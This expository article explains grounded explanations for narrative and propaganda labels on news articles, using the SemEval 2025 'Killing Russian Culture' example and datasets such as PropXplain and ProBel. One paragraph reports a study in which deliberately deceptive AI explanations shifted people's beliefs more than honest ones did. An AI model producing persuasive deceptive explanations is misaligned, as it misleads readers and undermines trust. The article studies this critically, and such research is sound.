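# Grounded explanations for labels assigned to news articles

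## What a grounded explanation has to show

A grounded explanation is a short text that uses passages from a news article to explain why the article was given a particular label. The label may name a narrative from a fixed list, such as "Climate change is beneficial", or it may mark the article as propagandistic. Media analysts and fact-checkers label articles this way, and researchers build software to help them label large numbers of them. Anyone who doubts a label, or has to defend it to a colleague, needs to see what in the article supports it.

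Here, the label is the category that an article receives, and the classifier is the model that assigns it. The justification is a short text, written by the classifier or a separate model, that gives the reasons for the label. An evidence passage is a stretch of the article that the justification's writer offers as support.

### The article "Killing Russian Culture"

SemEval is a long-running series of competitions in which research teams build systems for the same language task and the organisers score them. *SemEval 2025 Task 10* (Piskorski, Mahmoud and colleagues, 2025) describes a round on narratives in online news. It defines a narrative as a recurring claim, stated or implied, that promotes one interpretation of a developing news topic. The articles are in five languages and concern the war in Ukraine or climate change. One part of the competition was to classify the articles, and another,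 which 18 teams entered, was to explain the classification.

The organisers' running example is an article headlined "Killing Russian Culture". It opens with the Italian artist Jorit Agoch, who thinks Western public opinion now treats Russia as wholly evil and the West as wholly good. The author then says that Russians in the West have faced a wave of Russophobia since the start of the "special operation" in Ukraine, and that it has also reached the arts and sport. Concert halls and festivals have dropped singers, artists and directors. The Munich Philharmonic has broken with the conductor Valery Gergiev, and Carnegie Hall in New York has cancelled performances by the pianist Denis Matsuev. The author also counts Dostoevsky, Tchaikovsky and Shostakovich among the victims, and ends by asking how Russian culture withstands the aggression.

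Annotators labelled this article "Russia is the victim: The West is Russophobic". The words before the colon name the narrative, and the words after it name a narrower sub-narrative. The dataset also includes a one-sentence reference explanation, which the organisers compare with machine-written ones. The reference explanation presents Russia as "a victim of Western Russophobia with Russian culture being cancelled".

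That sentence is accurate, but a reader who has only that sentence cannot tell which events the author had in mind. On its task page, SemEval asks for an explanation of up to 80 words, grounded in the text fragments that provide the evidence. In the annotator guidelines, *Multilingual Characterization and Extraction of Narratives from Online News*, Stefanovitch, Mahmoud and colleagues ask for the people and institutions whose actions support the label, where there are any. The annotators had marked the Munich Philharmonic and Carnegie Hall as "bigots" in the author's account, but neither appears in the reference explanation.

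### Three questions about one justification

Faithfulness to the article means that every statement in the justification follows from the article's text. A reader can check this using only the article and the justification. For example, the justification can say that Carnegie Hall cancelled performances by Matsuev, but not that it cancelled all its Russian performers, because the article mentions only one pianist.

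The evidence passages have to meet the label's definition, not just share its topic. For "The West is Russophobic", Stefanovitch and colleagues require a statement that attributes the negative reaction to Russia's actions to Western countries' negative view of Russia, and not to the actions themselves. The definition therefore has two parts, a hostile reaction and a cause for it. The sentence about Gergiev supplies only the reaction, since it gives no reason for the orchestra parting with him. The cause comes from the earlier sentence about a wave of Russophobia, so a justification needs both sentences to meet the definition. One of the guidelines' own examples also contains both parts, with an unnamed country banning Tchaikovsky's ballets *because* it cannot stand Russia and its culture.

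Faithfulness to the classifier concerns the decision itself. The reasons in the justification have to be the reasons that produced the label. Wallat, Heuss and colleagues (2024), in *Correctness is not Faithfulness in RAG Attributions*, work out a close parallel for systems that retrieve documents, answer a question and cite the documents as sources. They call a citation faithful when three conditions hold:

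- the document is among those the system retrieved;
- the document supports the statement;
- the document had a causal effect on the statement.

Suppose a model is asked for the capital of Germany. It may answer "Berlin" from memory and then attach a document that happens to agree. The citation is correct, but the document did not produce the answer. This is called post-rationalisation. A model that took the answer from the document would give the same words and the same citation, so readers cannot tell the two cases apart from the output.

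Wallat and colleagues define faithfulness so that a citation cannot be faithful unless it supports its statement. For article labels, there is good reason to treat support and faithfulness separately, because a classifier can reach its decision for a bad reason and a justification can report that reason accurately. Wallat and colleagues also ask that citations be appropriate, meaning relevant and meaningful. This is close to fit, but a label with a written definition sets a stricter test than relevance.

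### Four justifications

The justifications in this table are illustrative, and so are the accounts of what moved the classifier.

| Justification | What the classifier relied on | What it fails |
|---|---|---|
| The author puts the cancelling of Russian musicians, such as the pianist Denis Matsuev at Carnegie Hall, down to a wave of Russophobia in the West. | The sentences on Russophobia and on cancelled musicians | Nothing |
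| The author blames Russophobia for the exclusion of Russian artists, including a ban on Tchaikovsky's ballets in Western theatres. | The sentences on Russophobia and on cancelled musicians | Faithfulness to the article |
| The author refers to the war in Ukraine as a "special operation". | The phrase "special operation" | Fit to the label |
| The author portrays Russians in the West as targets of a wave of Russophobia that has spread to the arts and sport. | The name "Gergiev", which in the training articles appeared mostly under this label | Faithfulness to the classifier |

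Tchaikovsky appears in the article as one of the dead victims, but the author mentions no ballet and no ban. This unsupported detail is easy to miss because it fits the label so well, and nearly the same detail illustrates the label in the guidelines. Even if some theatre really did ban the ballets, a justification of this article cannot include the ban because the author did not write about it.

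The justification about the "special operation" is accurate in that the phrase is in the article and did influence the classifier in this case. The phrase is still poor evidence for the label. It is Moscow's term for the invasion and hints at the author's sympathies, but it attributes nothing to Western prejudice. The label happens to be right, but an analyst would want to know that the classifier chose it for a poor reason, since a classifier influenced by the phrase will probably mislabel other articles that contain it. A writing model that substituted a better passage would make the justification look better and hide this fault.

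A reader who checks the justification in the last row against the article will find nothing wrong, because the author did write of such a wave and the passage meets the definition. The problem shows only in the classifier's behaviour, for instance if it gave the same label to an ordinary review of a Gergiev concert. The same justification would have passed if the classifier had relied on the sentences about Russophobia instead. Real justifications also fail in other ways, sometimes in several at once.

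### True to the article, not to the world

Even the sound justification in the table describes an author's claim without establishing whether Western institutions are in fact Russophobic. This matters more here than in most work on summarising news because, according to SemEval, fact-checkers and media credibility experts had identified a large fraction of the sources as potentially spreading misinformation or disinformation. Stefanovitch and colleagues nonetheless tell annotators to rely on the document alone. A grounded justification for an article full of falsehoods may therefore have to repeat some of them.

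The label does not mark the article as false either. Guimarães, Silvano and colleagues (2025), who present 1,056 articles with labels and explanations of the same kind in *NarratEX Dataset*, do not assume that every claim in their list of narratives is disinformation. In the running example, the concerts may really have been cancelled. The narrative is in the cause the author gives for the cancellations, so the label would still apply if a fact-checker confirmed every one.

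A reader can tell the two kinds of truth apart only by the wording. The guidelines suggest phrases such as "the text reports" when a claim can't be attributed to a person or institution in the article. Attribution is easy to omit, as one of the organisers' examples shows. The article in that example attacks the temperature records of the Met Office, Britain's weather service. The reference explanation attributes the first claims to the journalist Paul Homewood, the *Daily Sceptic* and the writer Christopher Booker, but ends by stating without attribution that the Met Office has no scientific certainty about a warming climate. Because that last sentence lacks the words "according to Homewood", someone who reads only the explanation could take it for the view of the people who built the system.

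### Plausibility

Plausibility is how convincing a justification seems to a reader. Explainability research usually contrasts it with faithfulness to the model. Sun (2026), in *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations*, takes this distinction from 2020 work by Alon Jacovi and Yoav Goldberg, and points out that an explanation can be readable and persuasive while misstating how the model reached its decision. A plausible justification can also fail on either of the other two questions. A reader without the article may well find the justification about banned ballets more convincing than the sound one, because a ban is more dramatic than a cancelled recital.

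*Deceptive Explanations by Large Language Models Lead People to Change their Beliefs* (Danry, Pataranutaporn and colleagues, 2025) reports an experiment in which 589 participants each rated 20 news headlines or trivia statements from "definitely false" to "definitely true". They then saw feedback from an AI system and could revise their ratings. The feedback was either honest or deceptive, and it gave either a verdict with an explanation or a verdict alone. Deceptive explanations changed beliefs more than honest explanations did, and more than wrong verdicts without explanations. The size of the effect may not carry over to narrative labels, because these explanations were about whether a statement is true and were generated to deceive. The direction of the effect is still a reason for caution about measuring support by asking readers whether they feel convinced.

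Participants did, however, give less credence to logically invalid explanations, where the reason did not bear on the conclusion. Readers can evidently notice some failures of that sort, and a reason that doesn't fit its label is a similar failure. But to judge fit, they would need to see the label's definition. Most people who see the label "The West is Russophobic" will guess its definition from the name, and few would guess that it depends on the cause of the hostility.

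A convincing justification also changes what readers do next. In *Show me the evidence*, Warren, Shklovski and colleagues (2026) gave 208 participants factual claims with an AI system's verdict on each, and put the underlying documents one click away. Participants considered whether to use the verdict or do more research. They named the documents as the most useful source of information, with or without a written explanation. Yet they used the documents less often when they also had an explanation, and turned to them when it seemed insufficient or flawed. This is sensible, but it means that well-written justifications are the most likely to go unchecked, whether or not the article supports them. Showing the passages beside the justification should help with the first two questions. It cannot help readers judge whether the justification is faithful to the classifier, because reading the article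 cannot reveal what the classifier relied on.

### Explaining a given label and explaining a prediction

In the SemEval explanation task the system does not choose the label. Piskorski and colleagues write the task as a function

f : (S, n) → T

where S is the text of the article, n is its dominant narrative (the label that annotators judged to describe the article as a whole), and T is an explanation of at most 80 tokens, the words and word-pieces that a language model handles. The guidelines mention another version, in which a system would explain its own predictions from the classification task, but the organisers went with the given labels. They released the test articles for explanation only after the classification round had closed. Both rounds used the same articles, so the labels would have given away the answers.

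When the label is given, people chose it, so there is no classifier decision for the explanation to be faithful to. Guimarães and colleagues had annotators highlight the evidence first and then answer why they had chosen that narrative, so their reference explanations record human reasons. A system can reproduce those reasons very well and still provide no information about any machine's decision. If a developer then connects it to a classifier, it will supply fluent reasons for whatever label it receives, regardless of how the classifier produced it. Training only on correct labels also gives the system no examples in which the right response is that the label does not fit.

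*ProBel* (Kmainasi, Shahroor and colleagues, 2026), by contrast, uses models that predict a label and also write an explanation for the label they predicted. Its collection holds about 48,000 Arabic and English texts, mostly sentences and paragraphs from the news, and a text counts as propagandistic when it contains at least one of 23 propaganda techniques. Because one model both decides and explains, we can ask whether the stated reasons produced the decision, but getting both from the same model does not guarantee that they did.

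*ProBel* uses reference explanations that a language model, GPT-o1, wrote from the correct labels and the passages that annotators had marked. When a model under test predicts the wrong label, its explanation supports a different label from the reference, so a low score may reflect the classification error rather than the quality of the explanation. Even when the model predicts the right label, the reasons in the reference may not be the ones that led to its prediction.

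*CAuSE* (2025), a study of classifiers that take images together with text, includes a case where an explanation agreed with the human reference but not with the classifier's decision. The classifier decided that the statement "The men are fishermen" followed from a picture. A rival explanation system gave reasons for a neutral verdict, which means that the picture does not settle whether the statement is true.

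## Collecting labelled articles and reference explanations

For SemEval's narrative task, people chose each label, marked the passages that support it, and then wrote the reference explanation. For two large propaganda datasets, one of them *ProBel*, a language model wrote the explanations after people had chosen the labels. Unlike the people who wrote SemEval's explanations, the model was explaining decisions it had not helped make.

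### From the article to the explanation

Piskorski and colleagues searched a news aggregator by keyword, ranked the results by relevance and by a classifier's score for persuasion techniques, and reviewed the candidates by hand. The collection is therefore rich in articles that push a narrative and can't be used to estimate how common a narrative is in ordinary news. Stefanovitch and colleagues explain that most of the suitable Portuguese-language sources were Brazilian, so the team machine-translated the Brazilian articles into European Portuguese and had annotators correct the translations. An evidence passage from a translated article may not contain the author's own words.

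Media analysts drew up the list of narratives by adapting earlier lists of pro-Russian and climate-contrarian claims. By the count of Guimarães and colleagues, it has 21 narratives, 11 on the war and 10 on climate change, which divide into 74 sub-narratives. Two annotators worked on each article, and each of them followed the same steps:

1. Read the article paragraph by paragraph. If a paragraph contains a narrative from the list, choose that narrative and then a sub-narrative, or "Other" if no sub-narrative fits. A paragraph can have several labels or none.
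2. Choose the article's dominant narrative, the one that best conveys the author's intent.
3. Highlight every passage that supports this choice.
4. Write an explanation of at most 80 words, in the language of the article.

Annotators must use their own words, quote only brief phrases, and do more than restate the label. The reference explanation for "Killing Russian Culture" falls short of the last rule because it adds only the cancelling of Russian culture to the label's wording.

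Annotators label the paragraphs first, so they have a record of where each narrative occurs before they judge the article as a whole. They highlight supporting passages after that judgment, so the highlights may include passages that did not influence it.

A curator then compared the two annotators' work and decided the final label. The curator also chose the better of their two explanations, merged the strongest parts of both, or wrote a new one if neither was adequate.

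The finished set has 1,681 documents with explanations: 1,215 for training systems, 140 for development and 326 for the final test.

| Language | Documents | Average length of explanation (tokens) | Agreement (alpha) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bulgarian | 464 | 23.2 | 0.540 |
| English | 301 | 32.5 | 0.409 |
| Hindi | 262 | 49.1 | 0.383 |
| Portuguese | 360 | 45.9 | 0.332 |
| Russian | 294 | 19.2 | 0.338 |
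| All | 1,681 | 34.0 | 0.449 |

The labels are very unevenly distributed. "Discrediting Ukraine" is the dominant narrative of 277 documents, and "Climate change is beneficial" of only three. 23 documents have the sub-narrative "The West is Russophobic". No document has "Other" as its dominant narrative, because annotators wrote explanations only for narratives on the list. The set therefore has no examples of how to explain that an article fits none of the listed narratives.

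The 1,056 articles that Guimarães and colleagues present overlap with SemEval's. Their Bulgarian, English and Portuguese counts exactly match SemEval's training and development sets, so if a system does well on both, the two results probably come from the same articles.

### What the agreement figure compares

The 0.449 in the table is Krippendorff's alpha, a measure of agreement that allows for chance:

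α = 1 − D_o / D_e

Here D_o is how often the annotators disagreed, and D_e is how often they would disagree if someone shuffled their labels at random. Alpha is 1 when annotators always agree and 0 when they agree only as often as they would by chance. Guimarães and colleagues give 0.667 as the recommended minimum.

The agreement figure that Piskorski and colleagues list under the explanation task measures how far annotators agreed on labels, not how similar their explanations were. Guimarães and colleagues report alphas for the choice of dominant narrative in Bulgarian, English, Portuguese and Russian, and all four are identical to SemEval's figures for the explanation task. Piskorski and colleagues also describe their figures as fine-grained, but these are for the broader narratives. Agreement on sub-narratives was lower, ranging from 0.299 in Portuguese to 0.486 in Bulgarian.

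A score of 0.449 suggests that the annotators disagreed on about half of the articles. This rough estimate assumes that their own choices were spread similarly to the labels in the finished set, where two documents picked at random have different dominant narratives about 90% of the time.

That is a lot of disagreement, but it dates from before the curators' review, and much of it is between similar labels. Annotators often confused "The West does not care about Ukraine, only about its interests" with "Ukraine is a puppet of the West". They also confused criticism of climate policies with criticism of the institutions behind them, since writers tend to attack both. In many other cases, both annotators saw the same narrative, but only one thought it strong enough to be dominant, and the other chose "Other".

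The final label is therefore often one of two that a trained reader could defend. A justification for the other label may cite real passages that meet that label's definition, but it would still count as wrong because the curator chose differently.

Guimarães and colleagues also compared the explanations, using only articles where both annotators had chosen the same dominant narrative. They used BERTScore, which measures how similar two texts are from a language model's numerical representations of their words. The averages ran from 0.691 for Russian to 0.749 for English articles on the war. Even a random stretch of an English article scores 0.659 on average against the reference explanation. Human explanations are more alike than that, but the score does not show whether two annotators gave the same reasons. Guimarães and colleagues say that people would have to judge this.

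### Explanations written from the correct label

In *PropXplain*, Hasanain, Hasan and colleagues (2025) had people label each text as propagandistic or not, and had OpenAI's reasoning model o1 write the explanations. Their dataset has about 21,000 Arabic news paragraphs and tweets and about 6,000 English sentences from the news. They used a model because explanations are hard to write by hand and earlier work had found GPT-4's explanations reliable. In pilot tests, they preferred o1's explanations to GPT-4o's.

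The prompt includes the correct label and instructions to write one explanation, in under 100 words and in a given language, of why the paragraph as a whole is or is not propagandistic. The explanation must be very specific to the paragraph. For propagandistic texts, the explanations also cover the propaganda techniques that annotators had marked. The prompt does not include instructions to check whether the label is right or to mention evidence against it.

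One example in *PropXplain* is a sentence in which a speaker recalls asking people for a half-billion-dollar bond. Annotators labelled it not propagandistic, and o1, given this label, explained that the sentence merely conveys an individual's experience. Llama 3.1, a smaller model that had to choose the label itself, called the sentence propagandistic because a personal anecdote is probably meant to persuade. Both explanations read well, but they use the same feature of the sentence to support opposite labels. If the annotators had chosen the wrong label, o1 would presumably have justified it just as fluently.

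About 73% of the English texts are not propagandistic, so most of the English reference explanations give reasons why a text uses no propaganda technique. These explanations have no particular passage to cite, because the claim is about the whole text. SemEval has no explanations of this kind.

Kmainasi and colleagues kept the Arabic texts for *ProBel*, added 97 English articles to the original 250, and again had o1 write the explanations.

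### What the ratings measure

Hasanain and colleagues had people rate the explanations in both test sets, 1,326 in Arabic and 922 in English. Three raters scored each explanation from 1 to 5 on four qualities.

| Quality | English | Arabic |
|---|---|---|
| Faithfulness | 4.72 | 4.35 |
| Plausibility | 4.71 | 4.42 |
| Clarity | 4.76 | 4.49 |
| Informativeness | 4.71 | 4.26 |

They measured agreement between raters with an index called r*wg(j):

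r*wg(j) = 1 − S² / σ²

S² is the variance of the ratings for one explanation. σ² is the largest possible variance, which is 4 on a five-point scale and occurs when half the raters give a 1 and half give a 5. For faithfulness, the average index was 0.94 in English and 0.90 in Arabic, which Hasanain and colleagues take as strong agreement.

The index cannot be compared with SemEval's 0.449, because it measures the ratings against the worst possible disagreement rather than against chance. If three raters ignored the explanations and each tossed a coin to decide between 4 and 5, the variance would average 0.25, which gives an index of about 0.94, the same as the English result. Krippendorff's alpha would be close to 0. A high index therefore shows that the ratings for each explanation were close together, but not that raters agreed on which explanations were better.

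Hasanain and colleagues also define "faithfulness" for the raters as "how accurately an explanation reflects the reasoning behind the assigned label", which is different from faithfulness to a classifier. The labels came from human annotators, not a classifier, and the raters saw only the text, its label and the explanation, not the annotators' reasoning. They could judge only whether the explanation was a good argument for the label. That is nearly the same as the plausibility criterion in the guidelines, so it is not surprising that the two averages are so close.

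The ratings are still useful evidence that the explanations fit their labels. Raters who could see the text found that the explanations supported the assigned label and were easy to understand. An invented detail would also have been fairly easy to notice, since the English texts average 24 words and the Arabic ones 33, but the same raters might miss one in the explanation of a full news article. Because they had to take the label as given, a high score is not evidence that the label was right.

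To save money, Kmainasi and colleagues did not repeat the ratings for the English texts they added. The English test set in *ProBel* has 3,993 texts, so people have rated the explanations for fewer than a quarter of them.

### People or a model as the writer

The best argument for human-written references is that the annotators who drafted them had read the whole article and chosen its label. They could also record doubts. In one English reference from the collection of Guimarães and colleagues, the annotator concedes that, although the headline amplifies fear of nuclear weapons, "most of the article has reporting character", which shows the reader that the label is a close call. o1 was prompted only to explain why the label applies, which leaves little room for such a remark.

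Human references tend to restate the label, and they can also be unfaithful to the article. One Bulgarian article in the same collection warns that warming could release ancient viruses from permafrost. The reference explanation attributes the danger to melting glaciers, which the article does not mention. Two annotators and a curator had the chance to correct this error. A system that wrote "permafrost" would be more accurate than the reference but slightly less similar to it.

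The length of the explanations also varies between languages. Hindi explanations are on average more than twice as long as Russian ones, although all annotators had the same 80-word limit. Some of the difference may come from the languages themselves and how software splits them into tokens, but the language teams may also have had different ideas of what a sufficient explanation is.

A model can write tens of thousands of explanations of fairly even length, including explanations for texts without propaganda. This makes model-written references attractive for training, which needs many examples, but they are riskier for testing. A system trained on o1's explanations will learn o1's phrasing and way of arguing, so testing it against more of o1's explanations will give it credit for resembling o1. It would be safer to train on model-written explanations and test on human-written ones that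 someone has checked against the articles.

### Keeping the highlighted passages

SemEval's annotators highlighted every supporting passage, but the released data does not seem to include the highlights. Guimarães and colleagues list four parts to each entry in their dataset: the document, the dominant narrative, the sub-narrative and the explanation. They say the highlighting was an intermediate step that helped annotators converge and helped curators with the explanations. They leave analysis of the highlights and experiments in generating explanations from them to future work. Piskorski and colleagues also describe the explanation data as articles, labels and explanations.

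Without the highlights, nobody can tell from the reference explanation for "Killing Russian Culture" whether the annotator relied on both of the sentences that the label's definition requires. The highlights would also let researchers compare two annotators by the sentences they chose, without a similarity score, and check whether a system cites the passages that people found. Researchers could also delete those passages from the article and see whether a classifier changes its label, which is impossible with a prose summary of the reasons.

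*ProBel*, by Kmainasi and colleagues, records each marked passage's exact position in the text and the name of a technique. People do not mark passages in exactly the same way. Agreement was 0.546 in Arabic and 0.535 in English on gamma, which accounts for both the position of a passage and its label. For Arabic, at least, this compares each annotator with the final version that experts settled on, so two annotators may well differ more from each other. A system that marks slightly different words from the reference may still have chosen the right evidence.

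Passages cannot replace the prose either, because a highlighted sentence does not explain how it meets the label's definition.

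## Finding the passages that support a label

The data SemEval released do not seem to include highlighted passages, so a team that wants to ground its explanations in evidence has to find that evidence itself. It can retrieve the sentences most similar to the label, train a model to mark passages, or ask a language model for exact quotations.

### Retrieving similar sentences

A team called bbStar used retrieval for SemEval's explanation task. Tyagi, Bouri and Gupta (2025), in *Improving Narrative Classification and Explanation via Fine Tuned Language Models*, describe how their system converts each sentence into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents its meaning. Sentences about similar things get similar lists. The system compares two embeddings a and b by their cosine similarity:

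cos(a, b) = (a · b) / (‖a‖ ‖b‖)

The top of the fraction multiplies the two lists number by number and adds up the products. The bottom divides by the lengths of the two lists, treated as arrows in space. The result is 1 when the arrows point the same way and 0 when they are at right angles. The procedure has four steps:

1. Split the article into sentences at full stops.
2. Compute an embedding for each sentence.
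3. Take the five sentences most similar to the dominant narrative.
4. Compare the sentences with the sub-narrative, and add any whose similarity exceeds the fifth score from step 3.

In an illustrative example, the narrative is "Russia is the victim", and the five closest sentences score 0.61, 0.58, 0.55, 0.52 and 0.49. The lowest score, 0.49, becomes the threshold for the sub-narrative, "The West is Russophobic". Two more sentences score 0.53 and 0.41 against the sub-narrative. The system adds only the first, so six sentences go to the language model that writes the explanation.

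Tyagi and colleagues wanted to avoid an arbitrary cutoff, but the number five is also arbitrary, and the system takes five sentences even if only one is relevant. "Killing Russian Culture" has six sentences below its headline, so step 3 alone would select most of the article. The rule also treats a score of 0.49 as equally close for both labels, although the wording of a label affects all the scores against it. Many sentences could pass if the sub-narrative's name shares a word with half the article, and none might pass if the name is more abstract.

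Splitting at full stops also cuts sentences at abbreviations. Hindi sentences usually end with a vertical stroke, so if the system really looks only for full stops, a "sentence" from a Hindi article may run to several paragraphs.

The team judged retrieval by the finished explanations, which were closer to the human references when retrieval was used. This is indirect evidence about the quality of the retrieved sentences, since a good writing model can produce a reasonable explanation from a mediocre selection.

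### Similar sentences that do not support the label

These three illustrative sentences all have much in common with the label "The West is Russophobic":

- The West is punishing our musicians out of sheer Russophobia.
- The foreign ministry again accused the West of Russophobia.
- The concert halls were reacting to the invasion, and talk of Russophobia in the West is nonsense.

The first promotes the narrative, the second reports that someone else promotes it, and the third rejects it. An embedding mostly captures what a sentence is about, so all three may score about equally well. The real article's sentence about Gergiev and Matsuev describes the hostile reaction that the label's definition requires, but doesn't mention the West or Russophobia.

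Sparacino, Toni and Dejl (2026), in *Embedding Models for Stance-Aware Argument Retrieval*, measured how often embedding models retrieve arguments that are on the right topic but take the wrong side. They gave each model a claim and an instruction to find arguments that either support or attack it. For Qwen3-Embedding-8B, the best of the three models they tested, 39.7% of the retrieved arguments were on topic but took the wrong side. To see why, they deleted words such as "supporting" from the query and measured the change in similarity. For arguments on the wrong side, the average change was only 0.036, so the instruction had almost no effect.

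A common remedy is a reranker, a slower model that processes the query and each candidate together and then reorders the candidates. It reduced the errors only to 38.5%. Training the embedding model on pairs of opposing arguments reduced them to 2%, but the trained model then gave too much weight to stance and too little to topic. On another test set, the share of arguments that took the right side of the wrong claim rose from 5.6% to 12.9%.

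The tests used arguments about claims rather than sentences from news articles, and bbStar used a different embedding model, so the rates may not carry over. The weakness probably applies to bbStar too, because its query is just a label, with no instruction about stance.

Much of the problem doesn't show up in SemEval's task because its labels are correct. If an article really does promote a narrative, most of the sentences similar to that narrative will probably promote it too. But if a classifier wrongly assigns "The West is Russophobic" to an article that debunks the idea, the retriever will still find five very similar sentences, and the writing model will receive what looks like good evidence for the label. Because similarity doesn't show whether a sentence supports or disputes the narrative, a person or a model has to check this by reading each sentence in context.

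### Marking passages inside the text

A model can also learn from human annotations which words to mark. In *ProBel*, Kmainasi and colleagues train models to find each passage that uses a propaganda technique and to name the technique. They compare two output formats, shown here for an illustrative sentence in which only the second "betrayed" is marked:

```
They betrayed us in spring, and they <span type="Loaded Language">betrayed</span> us again in autumn.

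[{"text": "betrayed", "label": "Loaded Language", "occurrence": 2}]
```

In the first format, the model copies the whole text and puts tags around the passage. In the second, it lists only the technique, the passage and an occurrence number, which identifies the right instance when a word such as "betrayed" appears more than once. A program then converts either output into positions in the original text. For tags, it checks whether the tagged words appear at the expected place and, if not, takes the nearest unused match. For the list, it looks for the numbered occurrence, first by exact match and then by allowing some differences in Arabic spelling and capitalization. It discards any passage it cannot find.

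Tags fail when the model changes the text while copying it, and they cannot mark overlapping passages. The list can include overlapping passages, but it fails when a passage is not copied exactly.

The scores combine precision, the share of the marked text that is correct, with recall, the share of the correct text that the model marked. For example, if a model marks 20 characters and 15 of them fall inside a 30-character reference passage, precision is 15/20 = 0.75 and recall is 15/30 = 0.5. Their harmonic mean, called F1, is 0.6. Overlapping text does not count if the model names the wrong technique.

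| System | Arabic, tags | Arabic, list | English, tags | English, list |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whole text marked as one passage | 0.082 | 0.082 | 0.038 | 0.038 |
| GPT-5, no training on the task | – | 0.218 | – | 0.180 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, trained to mark passages | 0.421 | 0.374 | 0.173 | 0.255 |

A small trained model does better than GPT-5, but even its best scores are low. This is partly because the model must choose among 23 techniques, so it may find the right words more often than the scores suggest. Neither format is better in both languages.

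*Strategies for Span Labeling with Large Language Models* (Semin, Dušek and Kasner, 2026) compared such formats on other tasks, including finding names and translation errors. Tags gave the most consistent results. Asking for the character positions of a passage worked badly because language models do not count characters reliably. Occurrence numbers helped greatly in an artificial test full of repeated phrases, raising the F1 of Llama 3.3 70B from 48.5 to 86.5 out of 100, but made little difference where most passages were unique.

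A news article can repeat a claim but attribute it differently. The headline of "Killing Russian Culture" states as fact that everyone in the West thinks Russia is absolute evil. The first paragraph quotes Jorit Agoch saying almost the same words. A justification should attribute the claim to Agoch if it cites the paragraph and to the article if it cites the headline, so the system has to record which passage it used.

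The texts in *ProBel* are short, so copying one out is easy. Tagging a full article means reproducing hundreds of words to mark a few, with a chance of error in each. Narratives also need longer passages than techniques do, since a single word can be an example of loaded language, but a claim about the West takes at least a clause.

### Asking for quotations and checking them

The easiest method is to give a language model the article and the label and ask it to quote the supporting passages. This needs no training data, but models often alter what they copy. Semin and colleagues note that models fix typos, change capitalization and even correct false statements. If an article spreads a falsehood, the false statement may be the evidence the reader needs to see. Similarly, a model that replaced "special operation" with "invasion" would remove a sign of the writer's sympathies.

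Firmer instructions help only a little. In *Evaluation and LLM-Guided Learning of ICD Coding Rationales* (2025), a study of codes assigned to medical notes, the researchers told a model to keep passages exactly as they appeared. Repeating the instruction three times made the copies somewhat more consistent, but still not exact. A program therefore has to check every quotation:

1. Search the article for the exact string.
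2. If that fails, allow for ellipses by searching for the pieces on either side of the dots, and ignore differences in formatting such as spacing, line breaks and the style of quotation marks.
3. Inspect whatever remains, and decide whether it is a faithful paraphrase or an invention.

Kartáč, Tovarys and colleagues (2026), in *VETSCORE*, carried out a check of this kind. Their field is veterinary questions, not news. They gave six models 67 questions based on real queries to a veterinary service, along with up to ten research articles for each question. The models had to support each claim with excerpts and say which lines they came from. The answers contained about 31 excerpts on average, each around 128 characters long. This table shows the percentage of excerpts that passed as the check became more lenient:

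| Model | Exact match | Ellipses allowed | Formatting differences also allowed | Faithful paraphrases also allowed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 93.3 | 93.9 | 98.3 | 99.8 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 88.5 | 87.3 | 96.6 | 99.7 |
| Qwen 3.5 397B | 84.4 | 84.7 | 93.8 | 98.3 |
| GPT-5.4 | 80.2 | 92.6 | 96.5 | 99.3 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 71.4 | 79.6 | 91.0 | 98.1 |
| Mistral Small 4 | 41.5 | 45.6 | 62.1 | 85.5 |

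GPT-5.4 often shortened its excerpts with ellipses, so checking only for exact matches would have made it look much less reliable than it was. More seriously, Mistral Small 4 wholly or partly invented more than 14% of its excerpts. Claude's match rate falls slightly when the check allows ellipses, so the looser check evidently missed some excerpts that the strict one had accepted.

The exact-match column counts only excerpts found on the lines the model cited. A justification of a single article may not need line numbers. If a match anywhere in the source counts, Gemini's rate rises to 94.1% and Mistral's to 49.7%. The last two columns depend on Gemini 3.1 Pro, which sorted the unmatched excerpts, including its own. It was 89% accurate on 100 cases the researchers labelled by hand.

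A check that allows ellipses can accept a misleading quotation. For example, "The Munich Philharmonic Orchestra … became victims of Russophobia" would pass a simple check because both pieces appear in that order in "Killing Russian Culture", but they come from different sentences, and the article presents the orchestra as a culprit. Requiring both pieces to come from the same sentence would catch this error, although an ellipsis can also hide a "not" within a sentence. A paraphrase may be harmless in an answer about a dog's medication, but when the label depends on an author's choice of words, the system should show the reader the original passage. The medical-coding study recovers original passages by finding stretches of the source that begin and end with the same characters as the inexact copy, then choosing the one with the greatest overlap.

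LogitMatch, a method from Semin and colleagues, prevents inexact copies by restricting what the model can write in a quotation. After the first word or word-piece, the model can only continue with the text that follows in the source or end the quotation. This requires control over how the model generates text, so developers can use it with models they run themselves but generally not with models they reach through a company's service.

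Even a perfect copy can be poor evidence, as the phrase "special operation" is for "The West is Russophobic".

### How model selections compare with human ones

People and models often differ in how much text they mark as evidence. Saha, Mitra and Dutta (2026), in *LLMs as Assessors*, used a collection of Wikipedia pages in which people had highlighted all the text relevant to a search query, and nothing else. The collection covers 120 queries from 2009 and 2010 and more than 10,000 pairs of a query and a relevant page. The researchers gave each model six examples and asked it to extract the relevant text.

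Llama 3.1 8B highlighted more than half of the page in 80.7% of the 2009 cases and 69.6% of the 2010 cases. People may have highlighted most of some pages too, so precision is better evidence that the model highlighted too much. Precision averaged 0.52 for 2009 and 0.47 for 2010, so about half of what the model highlighted was outside the human selection. Recall was only about 0.70 in both years, so the model also missed about 30% of what people had highlighted.

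GPT-4.1-mini was more precise, but with the same examples it selected more text than people did for 72.1% of the 2010 pages. When the examples came from very short pages, slightly more than half of its selections for 2009 were shorter than the human ones, so over-highlighting depends partly on the prompt. Both models are small and older, and current ones may behave differently.

Recall alone would not show that a model highlights too much text, because a model that highlights the whole article has perfect recall. Such highlighting helps a reader little, since checking it means reading the article again.

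Some models select too few sentences. In *Can LLMs Estimate Cognitive Complexity of Reading Comprehension Items?* (2025), models had to pick the sentences needed to answer test questions, and they often picked only one when experts had marked several. Gemma 2 27B had a precision of 86.4% and a recall of 78.3%. In the running example, one sentence would not be enough to support the label.

*Can LLMs extract human-like fine-grained evidence for evidence-based fact-checking?* (Jarolím, Fajčík and Makaiová, 2025) is the closest of these studies to news analysis. The study paired each of 186 Czech or Slovak claims, of the kind readers post under news articles, with a relevant text. Two people independently highlighted the smallest part of the text that supported the claim. Various openly available models then received a similar instruction and had to copy the passages exactly. The worst, Mixtral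 8x7B, failed to do so for 61.8% of the texts.

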